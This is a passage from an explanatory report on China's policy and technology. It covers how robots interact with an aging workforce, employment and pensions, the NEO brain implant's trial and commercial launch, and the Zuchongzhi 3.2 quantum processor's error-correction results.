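This is good evidence that employers respond to aging without waiting for a government plan, but it doesn't show that the response is large enough to make up for a shrinking workforce. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that workers received a smaller share of income in the industries most open to automation, which matters for pensions.

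Aging isn't the only factor that affects how many robots a country installs. Japan is older than China and has nearly three times its robot density, but Japanese installations fell by 19% in 2025. South Korea's have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, although its birth rate is even lower than China's. Factories buy robots when they expect to sell more goods, and aging can make it harder for a country's factories to increase sales.

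### What happened to Chinese workers

Studies of Chinese companies disagree about whether robots reduce employment because they measure companies' use of robots differently. Wang Yongqin and Dong Wen (2020), in *Economic Research Journal*, estimated listed manufacturers' exposure to robots from the number of robots in each company's industry and the make-up of its workforce. A 1% rise in exposure was associated with a 0.18% fall in the company's employment. Li Lei, Wang Xiaoxia and Bao Qun (2021), in *Management World*, used customs records to identify companies that had imported robots, and found that these companies hired more people, mainly because they produced and sold more.

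Both results can be right. A company that buys robots can cut its costs, take customers from its rivals and need more staff, while the rivals lay people off. Studies that cover only companies that buy robots don't count those job losses.

For the country as a whole it is better to follow people than companies. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang did this in *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), with a survey that returns to the same Chinese families every few years. They compared places whose industries took up many robots with places whose industries took up few. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between a typical place and a heavily exposed one:

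- employment was 7.5% lower;
- hourly earnings were 9% lower;
- people who kept their jobs worked 14% more hours;
- workers were more likely to take technical training, and also more likely to retire early.

Less educated workers were hurt most, and the effects were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. The study mainly covers the 2010s, when China had more young workers than it does now, so robots today may be filling more jobs that would otherwise go unfilled. Still, pay should not have fallen if employers had adopted robots only because they couldn't find workers.

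Robots are meant to make up for a shortage of workers, but in these places they led some workers to retire early, which is awkward for the government.

### Shortages and youth unemployment

China is short of welders even though many of its young people are unemployed. In August 2025, 18.9% of people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities who were not students and wanted work could not find it. The average urban unemployment rate that year was 5.2%.

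Education is a large part of the answer. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) estimates that 272 million people have a university or junior college education, up from 218 million in the 2020 census. More than 12 million students graduated in 2025. Most of them, and the parents who paid for their education, wanted it to lead to better work than twelve-hour shifts on a production line.

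The people who do such work are getting older. The average age of China's rural migrant workers, who staff much of its manufacturing and construction, rose from 34 in 2008 to about 43 in 2023. Many of the jobs are also in cities where rural migrants have trouble getting their children into school. The number of people living away from their registered home area fell from 376 million in the 2020 census to 358 million in the survey. Some of those 18 million will have registered in their new city, but others have probably gone home, which makes it harder for distant factories to recruit.

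Robots can ease a shortage of this kind by doing the jobs that young people refuse. They do much less to create the office and technical jobs that unemployed graduates want. The workers at greatest risk of losing their jobs to robots are people in their forties and fifties with little schooling, whom other employers often reject solely because of their age.

The plan shows at least as much concern about a shortage of jobs as about a shortage of workers. In EUCLERA's translation, Chapter 1 refers to "considerable pressure weighing on employment and personal income growth". Chapter 41 promises stronger support for industries that employ a lot of people, including construction, hotels and catering. Officials are to assess how major policies and projects affect jobs, and to improve the system for preventing mass unemployment. If a city subsidized robot waiters, it would support the plan's goals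 for robotics but undermine its goals for employment.

The plan offers training and information for workers displaced by technology. Box 18 calls for a regular survey of AI's effect on employment and more help for people who need to keep a job, retrain or find a new one. Training subsidies are to go directly to companies and trainees. The box includes no budget and no target for how many people to retrain. The survey may be the most useful item, because China has had to rely on academics for figures like those above, which arrive years late.

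### Robots and the alternatives

Whether robots are cheap depends on the alternatives open to an employer or government. At UBTech's 2025 prices, a humanoid still costs more than the workers it replaces, even if it works two shifts. Factories have bought so many industrial robots that the machines must often recover their cost, although local subsidies make some purchases look more economical than they are.

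Later retirement is the most obvious alternative to robots. Until 2025 most men in China retired at 60, women in office jobs at 55 and women in manual jobs at 50. A law that took effect that January raises these ages to 63, 58 and 55 over 15 years. Under the plan, officials are to carry out this change prudently, loosen age limits in employment and create more jobs suited to older people.

Raising the retirement age by one year delays retirement for about 23 million people. Many of them farm, have already stopped work or would have kept working anyway. If only a quarter are employees who would otherwise have left, the change keeps, by a rough estimate, nearly 6 million people in work. The age for men rises by one month every four months, so a full year's increase takes about four years and adds roughly 1.4 million workers a year. That is slightly more than all the industrial robots installed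 in 2025 could replace at 3.3 workers each, and the state saves money on pensions instead of spending it on machines. However, it works only if employers will keep people on, and a 58-year-old can't do every job that a 30-year-old can.

China also has too many workers in farming, which employs about a fifth of the workforce but produces 6.7% of GDP. Moving people from farms to cities drove much of China's growth for forty years and hasn't quite finished, but many of the remaining farmers are too old to start again in a factory.

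The plan's long-term response to the shrinking workforce is to encourage people to have more children. To stabilize the number of births, Chapter 37 promises childcare subsidies, tax relief, parental leave, wider insurance coverage for fertility treatment, and hospital births at essentially no cost to the family. Ford (2026), in *China*, reports for the German broadcaster DW that financial incentives have not had the desired effect so far. Births fell by 17% in 2025. In the study by Giuntella and colleagues, families in places with more robots had slightly fewer children, so automation may make this part of the plan a little harder to achieve.

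Growth in output per worker is the biggest alternative, though it gets less attention than any of these. China's GDP grew by 5.0% in 2025 and its output per worker by 6.1%, so the number of workers must have fallen by about 1%, or more than 7 million people. The economy grew despite losing more workers than demography alone required. Official figures may overstate growth, but even half that productivity growth would be well above the 0.8% fall in the working-age population. Robots contribute to productivity growth, as do ordinary machinery, software, better schooling and workers leaving farms. The plan is based on output per worker continuing to grow faster than GDP, which implies that employment will keep falling.

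### Pensions and customers

Suppose a factory worker who earns 80,000 yuan a year retires and a robot takes over. The factory makes as much as before, but the money that used to be the worker's wage goes to whoever owns the robot. The worker and the employer had been paying about 24% of that wage, or 19,200 yuan a year, into the pension system. Now nobody pays that money, and the retired worker starts to draw a pension.

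At the end of 2025, China had 2.6 people aged 16 to 59 for every person aged 60 or older. The ratio will be about 2.1 in 2030 and below 2 by 2035. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, projected that the main pension fund for urban employees would use up its reserves by 2035. Later retirement should delay that date.

Higher productivity can help fund pensions if it raises wages. If output per worker and pay both grew by 4% a year for ten years while the number of workers fell by 8%, the wage bill and pension contributions would both still be 36% higher. The number of people over 60 would rise by perhaps 35 to 40%, so China could just about afford to pay each of them today's pension, adjusted for inflation. It could not let pensions rise with wages, as retired people would surely expect, without higher contributions, even later retirement or money from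 other sources.

The state has other ways to fund pensions. Chapter 43 of the plan continues the transfer of shares in state-owned companies to the social security funds. If robots raise those companies' profits, some of the gain will reach pensioners without passing through wages. The chapter also calls for more gig workers and migrants to join the insurance schemes. A tax on profits or robots could fund pensions as contributions do, but the plan doesn't propose a robot tax.

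Weak demand is a harder problem than the shortage of workers. A shrinking workforce and an aging population are already straining the government's pension budgets and its plans for consumption, according to CommBank's *China's population falls for fourth straight year* (2026). The 15th Five-Year Plan describes the conflict between strong supply and weak demand as acute. In 2025, consumer prices did not rise, factory-gate prices fell by 2.6%, and industry used only about three-quarters of its capacity. Robots add to China's already abundant supply without adding to consumer demand.

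Robots could raise demand indirectly, by making goods cheaper or by making workers productive enough to earn more. One goal of the plan is for pay to rise in step with productivity. But in the places Giuntella and colleagues studied, hourly pay fell as robots came in. Families there kept up their spending by borrowing.

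## The NEO brain implant, from trial to sale

On 13 March 2026, the day after parliament adopted the plan, China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approved the brain implant NEO (Neural Electronic Opportunity) for sale. Tsinghua University and the Shanghai company Neuracle developed it for people whose hands are paralyzed by a neck injury. When they imagine grasping something, a powered glove closes their hand.

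The glove works well, and a year after surgery most people in the trial could also grasp better than before, even when not wearing it. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of that gain came from the implant and how much from hours of daily practice. Sales have started slowly, with 14 commercial implants by 5 December.

### Where the electrodes sit

Nerve cells produce tiny electrical signals, which weaken and blur as they pass through the skull. An electrode closer to the cells picks up a clearer signal but requires surgery. In Huanqiu's *脑机接口进入临床应用* (2026), Hong Bo, the Tsinghua professor who leads NEO's development, compares the head to an egg. The skull is the shell, and the dura mater, a tough membrane around the brain, is the skin just inside it. NEO's electrodes sit between the two. Hong likens this to listening to a meeting with an ear against the wall.

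| Position of the electrodes | Signal | Main drawback | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scalp | Weak and blurred | Crude control | Headsets for stroke rehabilitation |
| Under the skull, on the dura | Clearer | Surgery, with a risk of infection | NEO, Beinao-1 |
| Under the dura, on the brain's surface | Clearer still | Also bleeding and pressure on the brain | NeuroXess |
| Inside the cortex | Single nerve cells | Also tissue damage and scarring | Neuralink, StairMed |

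The American company Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel.

NEO's developers recorded from their first recipient's scalp as well as from his implant. On a score that penalizes both missed grasps and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the implant reached 0.90 and the scalp electrodes 0.16.

Electrodes inside the cortex can do much more than NEO's, including steering a cursor and decoding speech. However, Chen, Qing and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* that signals in the long-running American BrainGate trials lasted for years but gradually declined. In NEO's first recipient, the signals grew stronger over nine months.

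### From a thought to a closed hand

Before the operation, doctors scan the patient's brain to find the area that becomes active when the patient imagines grasping something. The surgeon opens the skull there and fixes two strips of four electrodes each to the dura, one over the region that controls movement and one over the region that handles touch. The electrodes connect to a titanium case 26 millimeters across and less than 6 millimeters thick, which sits in a groove in the skull.

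The operation takes an hour and a half, according to Science Popularization Times' *“硬币”入脑，“意念控物”不再虚无缥缈* (2026), but one at West China Hospital in Chengdu took 3 hours and 40 minutes (Yang, Sun and colleagues, *Perioperative management for invasive brain–computer interface implantation under surgical navigation*, 2026).

The implant has no battery to replace. A magnet holds a coil against the scalp, and the coil powers the implant through the skin. The implant sends brain signals out by radio, so there is no wire through the skin that could let in infection.

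A computer then looks for brain activity that indicates an imagined grasp. When someone imagines closing a hand, slower rhythms in this part of the brain (15 to 50 cycles a second) weaken and faster activity strengthens. The software compares these changes across the eight electrodes and several frequency bands. A second step checks for implausible sequences of guesses, such as grasping and letting go ten times a second. When the software detects a grasp, air inflates the glove and closes the hand. The glove opens when the patient stops imagining the grasp.

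In the first recipient, detection took about 1.2 seconds from a cue on a screen. Huanqiu's *脑机接口,唤醒脊髓损伤患者的“手”* (2026) gives the developers' figure as a few hundred milliseconds, which presumably excludes the person's reaction time. The developers also claim accuracy above 90%. The first recipient's accuracy was 94%, but guessing would have scored 77%, so the false-alarm score and a practical test are more informative. In the practical test, he had to move an object to a marked square within ten seconds. He always succeeded with the device, and 35% of the time without it.

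NEO detects only whether the user wants to grasp. It can't move one finger at a time, so the user can't type or button a shirt with it.

### The trial and its harms

After a feasibility study with four people, Neuracle began the main trial in May 2025. Surgeons at 11 hospitals implanted NEO in 32 people who could move their arms but not their fingers. According to Fudan University's medical newspaper (2026), rehabilitation had brought them no further improvement for three to four years.

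The main measure was the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), in which a person picks up and moves objects such as blocks, tubes and marbles. It has 19 tasks worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 57 points per hand. Six tasks test grasping and are worth up to 18 points in total.

All 32 participants met the trial's primary goal, a better grasp score with the device switched on, which many headlines reported as "100% success". The result shows that the decoder and glove work in people's homes, but it provides little evidence about recovery because the glove supplies the force. Wang Yihe, a neurosurgeon at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, says in Jianwen Consulting's *植入脑机接口一年后* (2026) that the device was designed to move the glove, while the doctors hoped for improvement without it.

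Scores with and without the device are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues first reported that their patient scored 6 points with his left hand after six months and had regained voluntary movement, but they did not make clear whether he was using the device. Yang, Sun and colleagues' *Correction* (2026) gives 18 points with the device on, up from 2 before surgery. That is the maximum for grasping, but he reached it with the help of the glove.

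Pandaily's *100% Success Rate* (2025) reports no device-related adverse events or device defects in 4,951 days of use across 32 people, an average of about five months each. With so few participants, a complication that affects up to 9% of patients could have gone unseen by chance. The term "device-related" also excludes some of what patients go through. The man in Chengdu had moderate head pain the night after surgery, which a painkiller relieved, and his doctors recorded no adverse events.

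Neuracle tested the implant's titanium case with accelerated aging and expects it to last more than 20 years in the body. The longest anyone has had the implant is about three years.

### What the 12-month figures measure

In December 2026, Mao Ying, the president of Shanghai's Huashan Hospital and a leader of the trial, presented results for participants a year after surgery. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026), 81.3% had significantly better upper-limb function without any assistive device, and their average hand-function score had risen by 20.56 points.

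上海科技's *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (2026) reports the percentage of all 32 participants whose ARAT grasp score with a bare hand improved, which works out to 26 people. At six months, 22 had improved. Jianwen Consulting reports that the six-month threshold was a gain of more than 6 points, and 6 points is a third of the grasp scale.

The 20.56 points must come from some other scale, because nobody can gain more than 18 on the grasp tasks. They are probably from the whole test, which is scored out of 57 for each hand, but the figure may be for one hand or for both added together. The developers added both hands for their first recipient, reporting a gain of 27 points from 16 for his right hand and 11 for his left. If they did the same here, the average participant gained about 10 points per hand. It is also unclear from Yicai Global's report whether the average covers all 32 people or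 only the 26 who improved.

Unaided function seems to have kept improving. In December 2025, Pandaily reported that participants' total upper-limb function without assistance had improved by an average of 10.71 points, at an average of about five months after implantation.

### How much training alone might explain

The developers think patients' hands improve even without the glove because training may strengthen surviving connections at the injury. Each time a patient imagines grasping and the glove closes the hand, the brain's command travels down the spinal cord at about the same time as the feeling of movement travels up. Patients repeat this thousands of times. Measurements in the first recipient fit this theory. A small electric shock to a nerve in his arm produced a larger response in his brain after nine months than after one. His injury was also more than ten years old and doctors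 had classed it as complete, so spontaneous recovery is very unlikely.

The same is true of the 32 people in the trial. Their long plateau is the best argument that the implant had an effect, but it shows only that their previous rehabilitation had stopped working, and NEO came with far more rehabilitation. Wang says patients train for two to four hours a day. One participant had given up professional therapy and gone home to Shaanxi before the trial. Dong, an early recipient in Shanghai, trained for at least six hours a day, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). He practices with wooden balls, blocks, glass beads and steel balls, much like the objects in the test, so some of his gain may be skill at the test itself.

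Better-controlled trials of scalp interfaces after stroke give some reason for doubt. *Effects of Brain-Computer Interface-Controlled Hand Robot Training on Post-Stroke Recovery* pooled trials in which both groups trained with a robotic hand for the same time, but only one controlled it with brain signals. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between the groups. With soft gloves, the groups using brain control gained 2.8 points more on a 66-point arm test, but the uncertainty range ran from 6 points fewer to 12 more. Patients using brain-controlled exoskeletons, however, gained 5.8 points more than those given ordinary therapy. The benefit may therefore come more from the robot than from the brain signal.

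In *The ReHand-BCI trial*, stroke patients in the control group wore the same robotic hand as the treatment group, but with a sham interface. Only the group with the real interface improved significantly on the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), though median scores rose by practically the same amount in both groups, from 8.5 to 20 with the real interface and from 3 to 15 with the sham.

These patients had damaged brains and intact spinal cords, and a scalp signal is much poorer than NEO's, so the results may not apply to NEO. A closer comparison is the Up-LIFT trial, which treated 60 people with paralyzed hands by stimulating the spinal cord through the skin. *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* reports that 72% of them met the trial's criteria for improvement in both strength and function. The criteria differ from NEO's, so nobody can rank the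 two treatments, but the Up-LIFT treatment needs no brain surgery. Up-LIFT participants also did two months of rehabilitation before stimulation began, which gave the researchers a baseline.

Neuracle could settle much of this in its next trial. Every participant would receive the implant, but for the first six months a timer would control the glove for half of them, while brain signals would control it for the rest.

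### What a better grasp changes

Jianwen Consulting interviewed three participants more than a year after their operations. Xiaoyuan can lift a full water bottle with his bare hand and pour from it, but he can't use chopsticks. He most wants to insert his own catheter, because he can't leave home for long without a relative to do it, but that takes finger control he doesn't have. Bai Xin still straps a spoon to her hand at meals. Li Rong can now move three fingers slightly but can't pull on thick trousers.

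Wang says the developers chose grasping because it is a coarse movement that recovers more easily, which would bring approval sooner. That was sensible for a first product, but it means someone can count among the 81.3% and still need almost as much help as before.

Some recipients value other changes more. Dong has not needed a catheter in the two years since his operation, and the first recipient can lift his legs a little. The trial was not designed to measure either change. Xiaoyuan also noticed better bladder control, but he had started a new drug and couldn't tell whether the drug or the implant had helped.

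### From approval to the fourteenth sale

NEO entered the NMPA's special review for innovative devices in August 2024 and was approved 19 months later. It is approved for people aged 18 to 60 with paralysis of all four limbs from a neck injury, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Startup Neuracle’s BCI System Is First in World to Be Cleared*.

Whether NEO's approval was a world first depends on what counts as a brain-computer interface. Chen and colleagues list five such products approved in China. One of them, approved in 2025, is an implant for Parkinson's disease that records brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a similar device for epilepsy in 2013. NEO is the first approved implant that a paralyzed person can use to control a machine.

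Doctors at Huashan Hospital wrote the first prescription on 13 July and operated the same day. The patient, Xu, had injured his neck in a car accident ten years earlier. He can now pick things up and pour water with the glove, but told Yicai Global that he would like something lighter and more precise. Surgeons had completed 12 commercial implants by early November and 14 by 5 December, or about one every ten days since July.

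Price is probably one reason for the slow start. Neuracle does not appear to have published a price for the device, though it told China Daily (*Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod*, 2026) that it would try to cut manufacturing costs to make it affordable for patients. The published prices cover only the surgeon's work. Hubei, the first province to set them, allowed 6,552 yuan for implanting a device and 3,139 yuan for removing one.

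Two days after approval, the national insurance authority gave NEO a code, as GMT8 Press' *The world's first brain-computer interface innovative product has obtained medical insurance coding* (2026) reports. The code lets hospitals and insurers identify the product but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. By June, national insurance did not broadly reimburse any of the approved interfaces, according to Chen and colleagues. The one scheme known to pay for NEO is Huhuibao, a cheap commercial policy backed by the Shanghai government. It covers up to 30%, according to Yicai's *洪波：今年是我国脑机接口发展具有里程碑意义的一年* (2026), and the patient pays the rest.

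### Other implants, and Neuralink

About 120 people in China had lived with a brain-computer interface for more than a month by November, according to Hong. This fits what the companies report. NEO had 48 recipients, including those in the trials, the Beijing device Beinao-1 had more than 40, and StairMed, a Shanghai company that puts flexible electrodes into the cortex, had 42. The total is over 130, so some recipients must have had their implants removed or received them less than a month earlier. Researchers worldwide implanted devices in 67 people from 1998 to 2023, according to Chen and colleagues' survey.

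Beinao-1 also rests on the dura. Its registration trial is fully enrolled, and its makers plan to apply for approval in 2027.

NeuroXess, another Shanghai company, places its electrodes under the dura, directly on the brain. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that the company began a registration trial at Huashan on 7 July and entered the special review two weeks later. The special review gets a device examined sooner, but NeuroXess still has to finish its trial and pass a full technical assessment. If it takes as long as Neuracle did, approval will come in early 2028.

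The company reports good results in individual patients, including a 28-year-old who steers a wheelchair and a 26-year-old who can eat unassisted. It also says it has completed 60 clinical trials, but 60 is almost certainly the number of patients, since Jiemian News' *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* reported 54 exploratory cases in December 2025. A new factory in Jiangxi is meant to produce tens of thousands of sets a year, which looks very optimistic compared with 14 sales of NEO.

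Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has no product on sale. It had 21 people in its trials in January 2026, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*, and *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders*, a review from October, still lists its main study as ongoing. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 channels inside the cortex, while NEO has eight electrodes outside the brain, and Neuralink's users control computers directly. The Next Web is right that China reached the market first by building a more modest device. StairMed is the better comparison with Neuralink because its electrodes also go into the cortex, and it has given implants to twice as many people as Neuralink had in January.

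Li Xiaojian, a Guangdong professor and founder of an interface company, told Qi that American projects move more slowly but put more weight on solid clinical data, while China has the advantage of many patients. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that China leads in registered trials and approved products, but that foreign groups have much longer experience with implants and better results in controlling computers and decoding speech.

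### Rules, goals and money

On 30 June 2026 the NMPA defined what counts as a medical brain-computer interface. A product has to:

- record signals from the brain or spinal cord;
- decode them in real time and run mainly on the result;
- interact with the patient as it does so;
- aim to improve or replace a lost function of the nervous system.

Implants fall into Class III, the strictest class. The three scalp systems on sale are in Class II. A headband for games or meditation is outside the definition.

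In September the agency approved another standard, which takes effect a year later. It covers how companies collect, label, store and control access to the brain recordings they use to train AI (Du and Li, 2026, *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*). Software trained on poorly labeled recordings may close a hand around a hot cup when the user wanted to let go.

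Seven authorities set the industry's official goals in a 2025 guideline. By 2027 they want breakthroughs in key technologies and advanced systems of technology, industry and standards. Xinhua's *China's brain-computer interface sector achieves accelerating progress* (2026) reports that by 2030 they want China's overall strength to rank among the world's leaders and two or three companies to have global influence. These goals are firmer than anything in the five-year plan, but ranking among the leaders is a low bar for a country that already has the first approved implant of its kind. Getting foreign regulators to approve a Chinese implant would be a harder test.

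Chinese interface companies raised 9.5 billion yuan in 99 deals in 2026 up to 14 September, nearly four times the total for 2025, according to Yicai Global, which cites the database ITjuzi. China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) uses the same database but reports only 9.37 billion yuan in 104 rounds from 2013 to May 2026. The two counts must cover different sets of companies, so part of the nearly fourfold rise may be due to how the companies were defined.

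Even the lower figure is large for an industry with so few products to sell. A consultancy under MIIT expects the Chinese market to reach 6.14 billion yuan in 2028. Scalp devices, which already have several hundred thousand users, will probably make up most of it.

### Decoding Chinese speech

The plan's entry on brain-computer interfaces calls for databases of Chinese-language material, and a trial in Shanghai shows why methods developed for English aren't enough. A typical English speech decoder records from the brain area that moves the lips, tongue and jaw, works out which sounds the person is trying to make and joins them into words. In Mandarin, the syllable *ma* can mean mother, hemp, horse or scold depending on its pitch, which comes mostly from the larynx. Even with the right tone, a syllable such as *shì* can stand for dozens of characters.

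Researchers from Fudan University, StairMed and other institutions used two sets of electrodes with 256 channels each. One set records the movements that form sounds, and the other records activity related to tone. Software decodes the two streams separately and combines them into syllables. A large language model then uses the context to choose the characters (Jiang Qingling, 2026, *“我的生活有奔头了”，中国学者让渐冻症患者“说话”*).

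The first user is a 53-year-old former kindergarten teacher, Li, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. Her husband could understand only a small part of what she said. She received the implant on 1 September 2026, trained on 500 everyday sentences, and after a little over a month could say what she liked. Science and Technology Daily's *国内首例汉语双靶点脑机接口临床试验成功* (2026) gives her results:

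| Way of communicating | Characters a minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li, trying to speak aloud | about 80 | over 95% |
| Li, speaking silently | about 110 | over 90% |
| Fastest existing aid | about 50 | – |
| Ordinary speech | over 150 | – |

At these rates she could see up to four wrong characters a minute when speaking aloud and eleven when silent. A listener can usually work out what she means despite that many errors. These results come from one patient, and her disease will progress, so the decoder may need regular retraining. Still, being able to talk to her family again probably changes her life more than a better grasp changes Xiaoyuan's.

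Data are scarce because only people with implants can produce them, a limit similar to the one in robotics. The Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai is setting up a national center with Tsinghua and Huashan to pool recordings from different hospitals and devices.

### Stroke and an aging population

Official guidelines on elderly care promote brain-computer interfaces alongside humanoid robots, but NEO has almost nothing to do with aging and is not approved for people over 60. Spinal injuries are also fairly rare. China would have about 70,000 new traumatic cases a year at the rate Yang and colleagues cite, 49.8 per million people, and only some of those would be the right kind of injury for NEO.

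An interface that helped stroke patients could matter to an aging country. A national survey in 2020 estimated that 17.8 million Chinese adults had had a stroke and that 3.4 million had a first stroke each year. Of the 134 interface trials that Chen and colleagues found in the national registry, 87 were on stroke, and 70 of those used scalp devices. Ma Chiyuan, a neurosurgeon in Nanjing, said in Yangtse Evening Post's *江苏首家脑机接口临床病房首例患者* (2026) that the hospital had started a trial of implants for stroke because stroke patients far outnumber people with neck injuries.

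With a typical scalp system, patients imagine moving a weak arm, and when the system detects the right brain activity, a robot or electrical stimulation moves the arm for them. The evidence is mildly encouraging. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a multicenter trial in which patients who added four weeks of this training to standard therapy improved more than those who had standard therapy alone. But the extra training time is itself a likely cause, given the results of the trials with equal training time. A hospital short of therapists might get equally good results from a robotic glove without a headset.

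Other diseases of old age get little attention. Only five of the 134 trials were on cognitive impairment and three on neurodegenerative disease. Of the approved products, the self-adjusting implant for Parkinson's disease will probably help the most older people, though few people would recognize it as a brain-computer interface.

### Consent and private thoughts

Li Rong hesitated on the day of his operation because he wasn't sure the use of one hand was worth a hole in his skull. He decided to take the risk after a doctor showed him a video of the first recipient lifting a leg. NEO's training doesn't target the legs, and the trial didn't measure leg movement. The video was genuine, but it showed one man's best result, which is a poor guide to what other patients can expect. Wang says patients nearly always hope for more than they get, and he tries to lower their expectations.

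*Consent in flux* argues that consent can also weaken after surgery if users come to experience the interface as part of their own body. One of Ma's patients described something similar, saying that his hand and brain had become one. Such a person might find it hard to refuse a software update or a request for more data from the company that keeps the hand working.

The company might also go out of business. The American firm Second Sight stopped supporting the retinal implants of more than 350 people when it ran short of money around 2020. NEO depends on an external coil, a computer and a glove. Most companies now raising money for brain implants have no approved product.

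The usual reassurance about privacy, that interfaces can't read minds, is true of NEO, which can tell a grasp from a rest. Science Popularization Times explains that a device can't tell that someone wants hotpot for dinner, only that they are choosing a character on a screen. This was already less true of speech implants, and six months later Li was producing sentences without making a sound. She was trying to communicate, so this wasn't mind reading, but silent speech is close to private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for privacy-preserving speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues decoded some words that participants had only imagined saying. They also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password.

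The language model can also turn a garbled signal into a fluent sentence that the patient never intended, because it picks the most likely characters. This hardly matters in a family chat, but a doctor or a court might want to know how much of a statement about medical treatment or a will came from the patient.

Stored brain recordings are harder to protect than thoughts in the moment. The national data center will need raw signals from many patients, and software written ten years from now may extract information from those signals that nobody can extract today, such as early signs of dementia. China's personal information law treats health data as sensitive and requires separate consent to use it, but patients can't really consent to discoveries that no one has made yet. Makers of consumer headbands, which have many more users than the implant companies, must also follow that law but not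 the NMPA's new standard for brain data.

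## The Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor and the goal of a fault-tolerant quantum computer

Zuchongzhi 3.2 is China's main step so far toward the fault-tolerant quantum computer in the plan. The processor has 107 superconducting qubits and belongs to the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. In December 2025 its builders showed that it stores information better when they spread the information over more qubits. On 4 December 2026 they reported in *Science* a set of basic operations on information protected this way.

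The operations still fail far too often for any useful calculation, and American groups are ahead on accuracy. Quantum computing also has less to do with labor shortages than any other technology in the plan. A quantum computer can't do any job that employers struggle to fill, and building one takes physicists and engineers, who are scarce themselves. The *Science* paper alone has more than 100 authors.

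### Errors and the surface code

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two. A quantum algorithm makes these combinations interfere so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. Each qubit on Zuchongzhi is a tiny superconducting circuit kept near absolute zero and controlled with microwave pulses. An operation on one or two qubits is called a gate.

Heat, stray fields and imperfect pulses easily disturb a qubit. They can swap its 0 and 1 (a bit flip) or change how the 0 and 1 parts of its state interfere (a phase flip). *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the *Science* paper, reports average error rates of 0.5% for a two-qubit gate and 1.1% for a measurement. At 0.5%, a calculation with a million two-qubit gates would contain about 5,000 gate errors.

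Engineers can't protect a qubit by copying it, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and they can't check it directly, because measurement destroys its combination of 0 and 1. The surface code avoids both problems by spreading one logical qubit over a grid of physical qubits. Data qubits hold the information, while each measuring qubit compares up to four neighboring data qubits without revealing their individual values. If the result of a comparison changes from one round to the next, an error has probably happened nearby. A program called a decoder then works out which errors best explain the changes.

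The size of the grid determines the code distance, *d*, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any comparison showing it. A grid of distance *d* has *d*² data qubits and *d*² − 1 measuring qubits, which makes 17 in all at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7. To mislead the decoder, about (*d* + 1)/2 errors have to line up, or two at distance 3 and four at distance 7. This gives a rough rule:

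logical error rate ≈ A × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, A is a constant, and p_th is the threshold, about 1% for the surface code. If p is half the threshold, the last factor is (1/2)² = 1/4 at distance 3 and (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 at distance 7, so the larger grid cuts logical errors by a factor of 4. If p were a tenth of the threshold, it would cut them by a factor of 100. Above the threshold, a larger grid increases logical errors, because the extra qubits add more errors than the code can correct. Julian Kelly, Google's director of quantum hardware, told the American Physical Society (2024) that there is no point in error correction until a machine is below the threshold.

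### The plan's two machines

The fault-tolerant universal computer is the more ambitious of the plan's two machines. It could run Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers and so breaks RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Chemists would use the computer to work out how electrons behave in molecules too complicated for ordinary computers. Both uses need many logical qubits and billions of operations. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take just under a million physical qubits and less than a week.

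A specialized quantum computer might simulate a magnetic material or draw random samples from a complicated distribution. It can often work without error correction, so physicists can build a large one now, but users have to find a problem that suits it.

### Storing one qubit at distance 7

A distance-7 grid takes up nearly all of Zuchongzhi 3.2. In the experiment published in December 2025, each increase of two in the code distance divided the logical error rate by 1.40, according to Quantum Computing Report (2025). Under the rule above, this factor is p_th/p, so the chip's physical errors were at about 71% of the threshold. It was the first such result outside the United States, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Demonstrates Quantum Error Correction Using Microwaves, Narrowing Gap With Google* (2025).

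The team's main advance was reducing leakage. A superconducting qubit has energy levels above the two that represent 0 and 1, and it sometimes slips into one of them. It can stay there for many rounds and disturb its neighbors, producing clusters of errors that the simple rule doesn't allow for. The USTC team used carefully timed microwave pulses to push leaked qubits back. After 40 rounds, this had cut leakage by a factor of 72, to about 0.06%. Since microwave lines already run to the qubits, the method should need less extra wiring than one that relies on direct-current pulses, which matters because wiring is a serious constraint on fitting thousands of qubits into a refrigerator.

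Quantum Computing Report is too generous in concluding that China has reached parity with Google in fault-tolerant hardware. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) had already reported below-threshold error correction on Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, with errors falling by a factor of 2.14 each time the code distance increased by two. Going from distance 3 to distance 7 cuts errors 4.6-fold on Willow but not quite twofold on Zuchongzhi.

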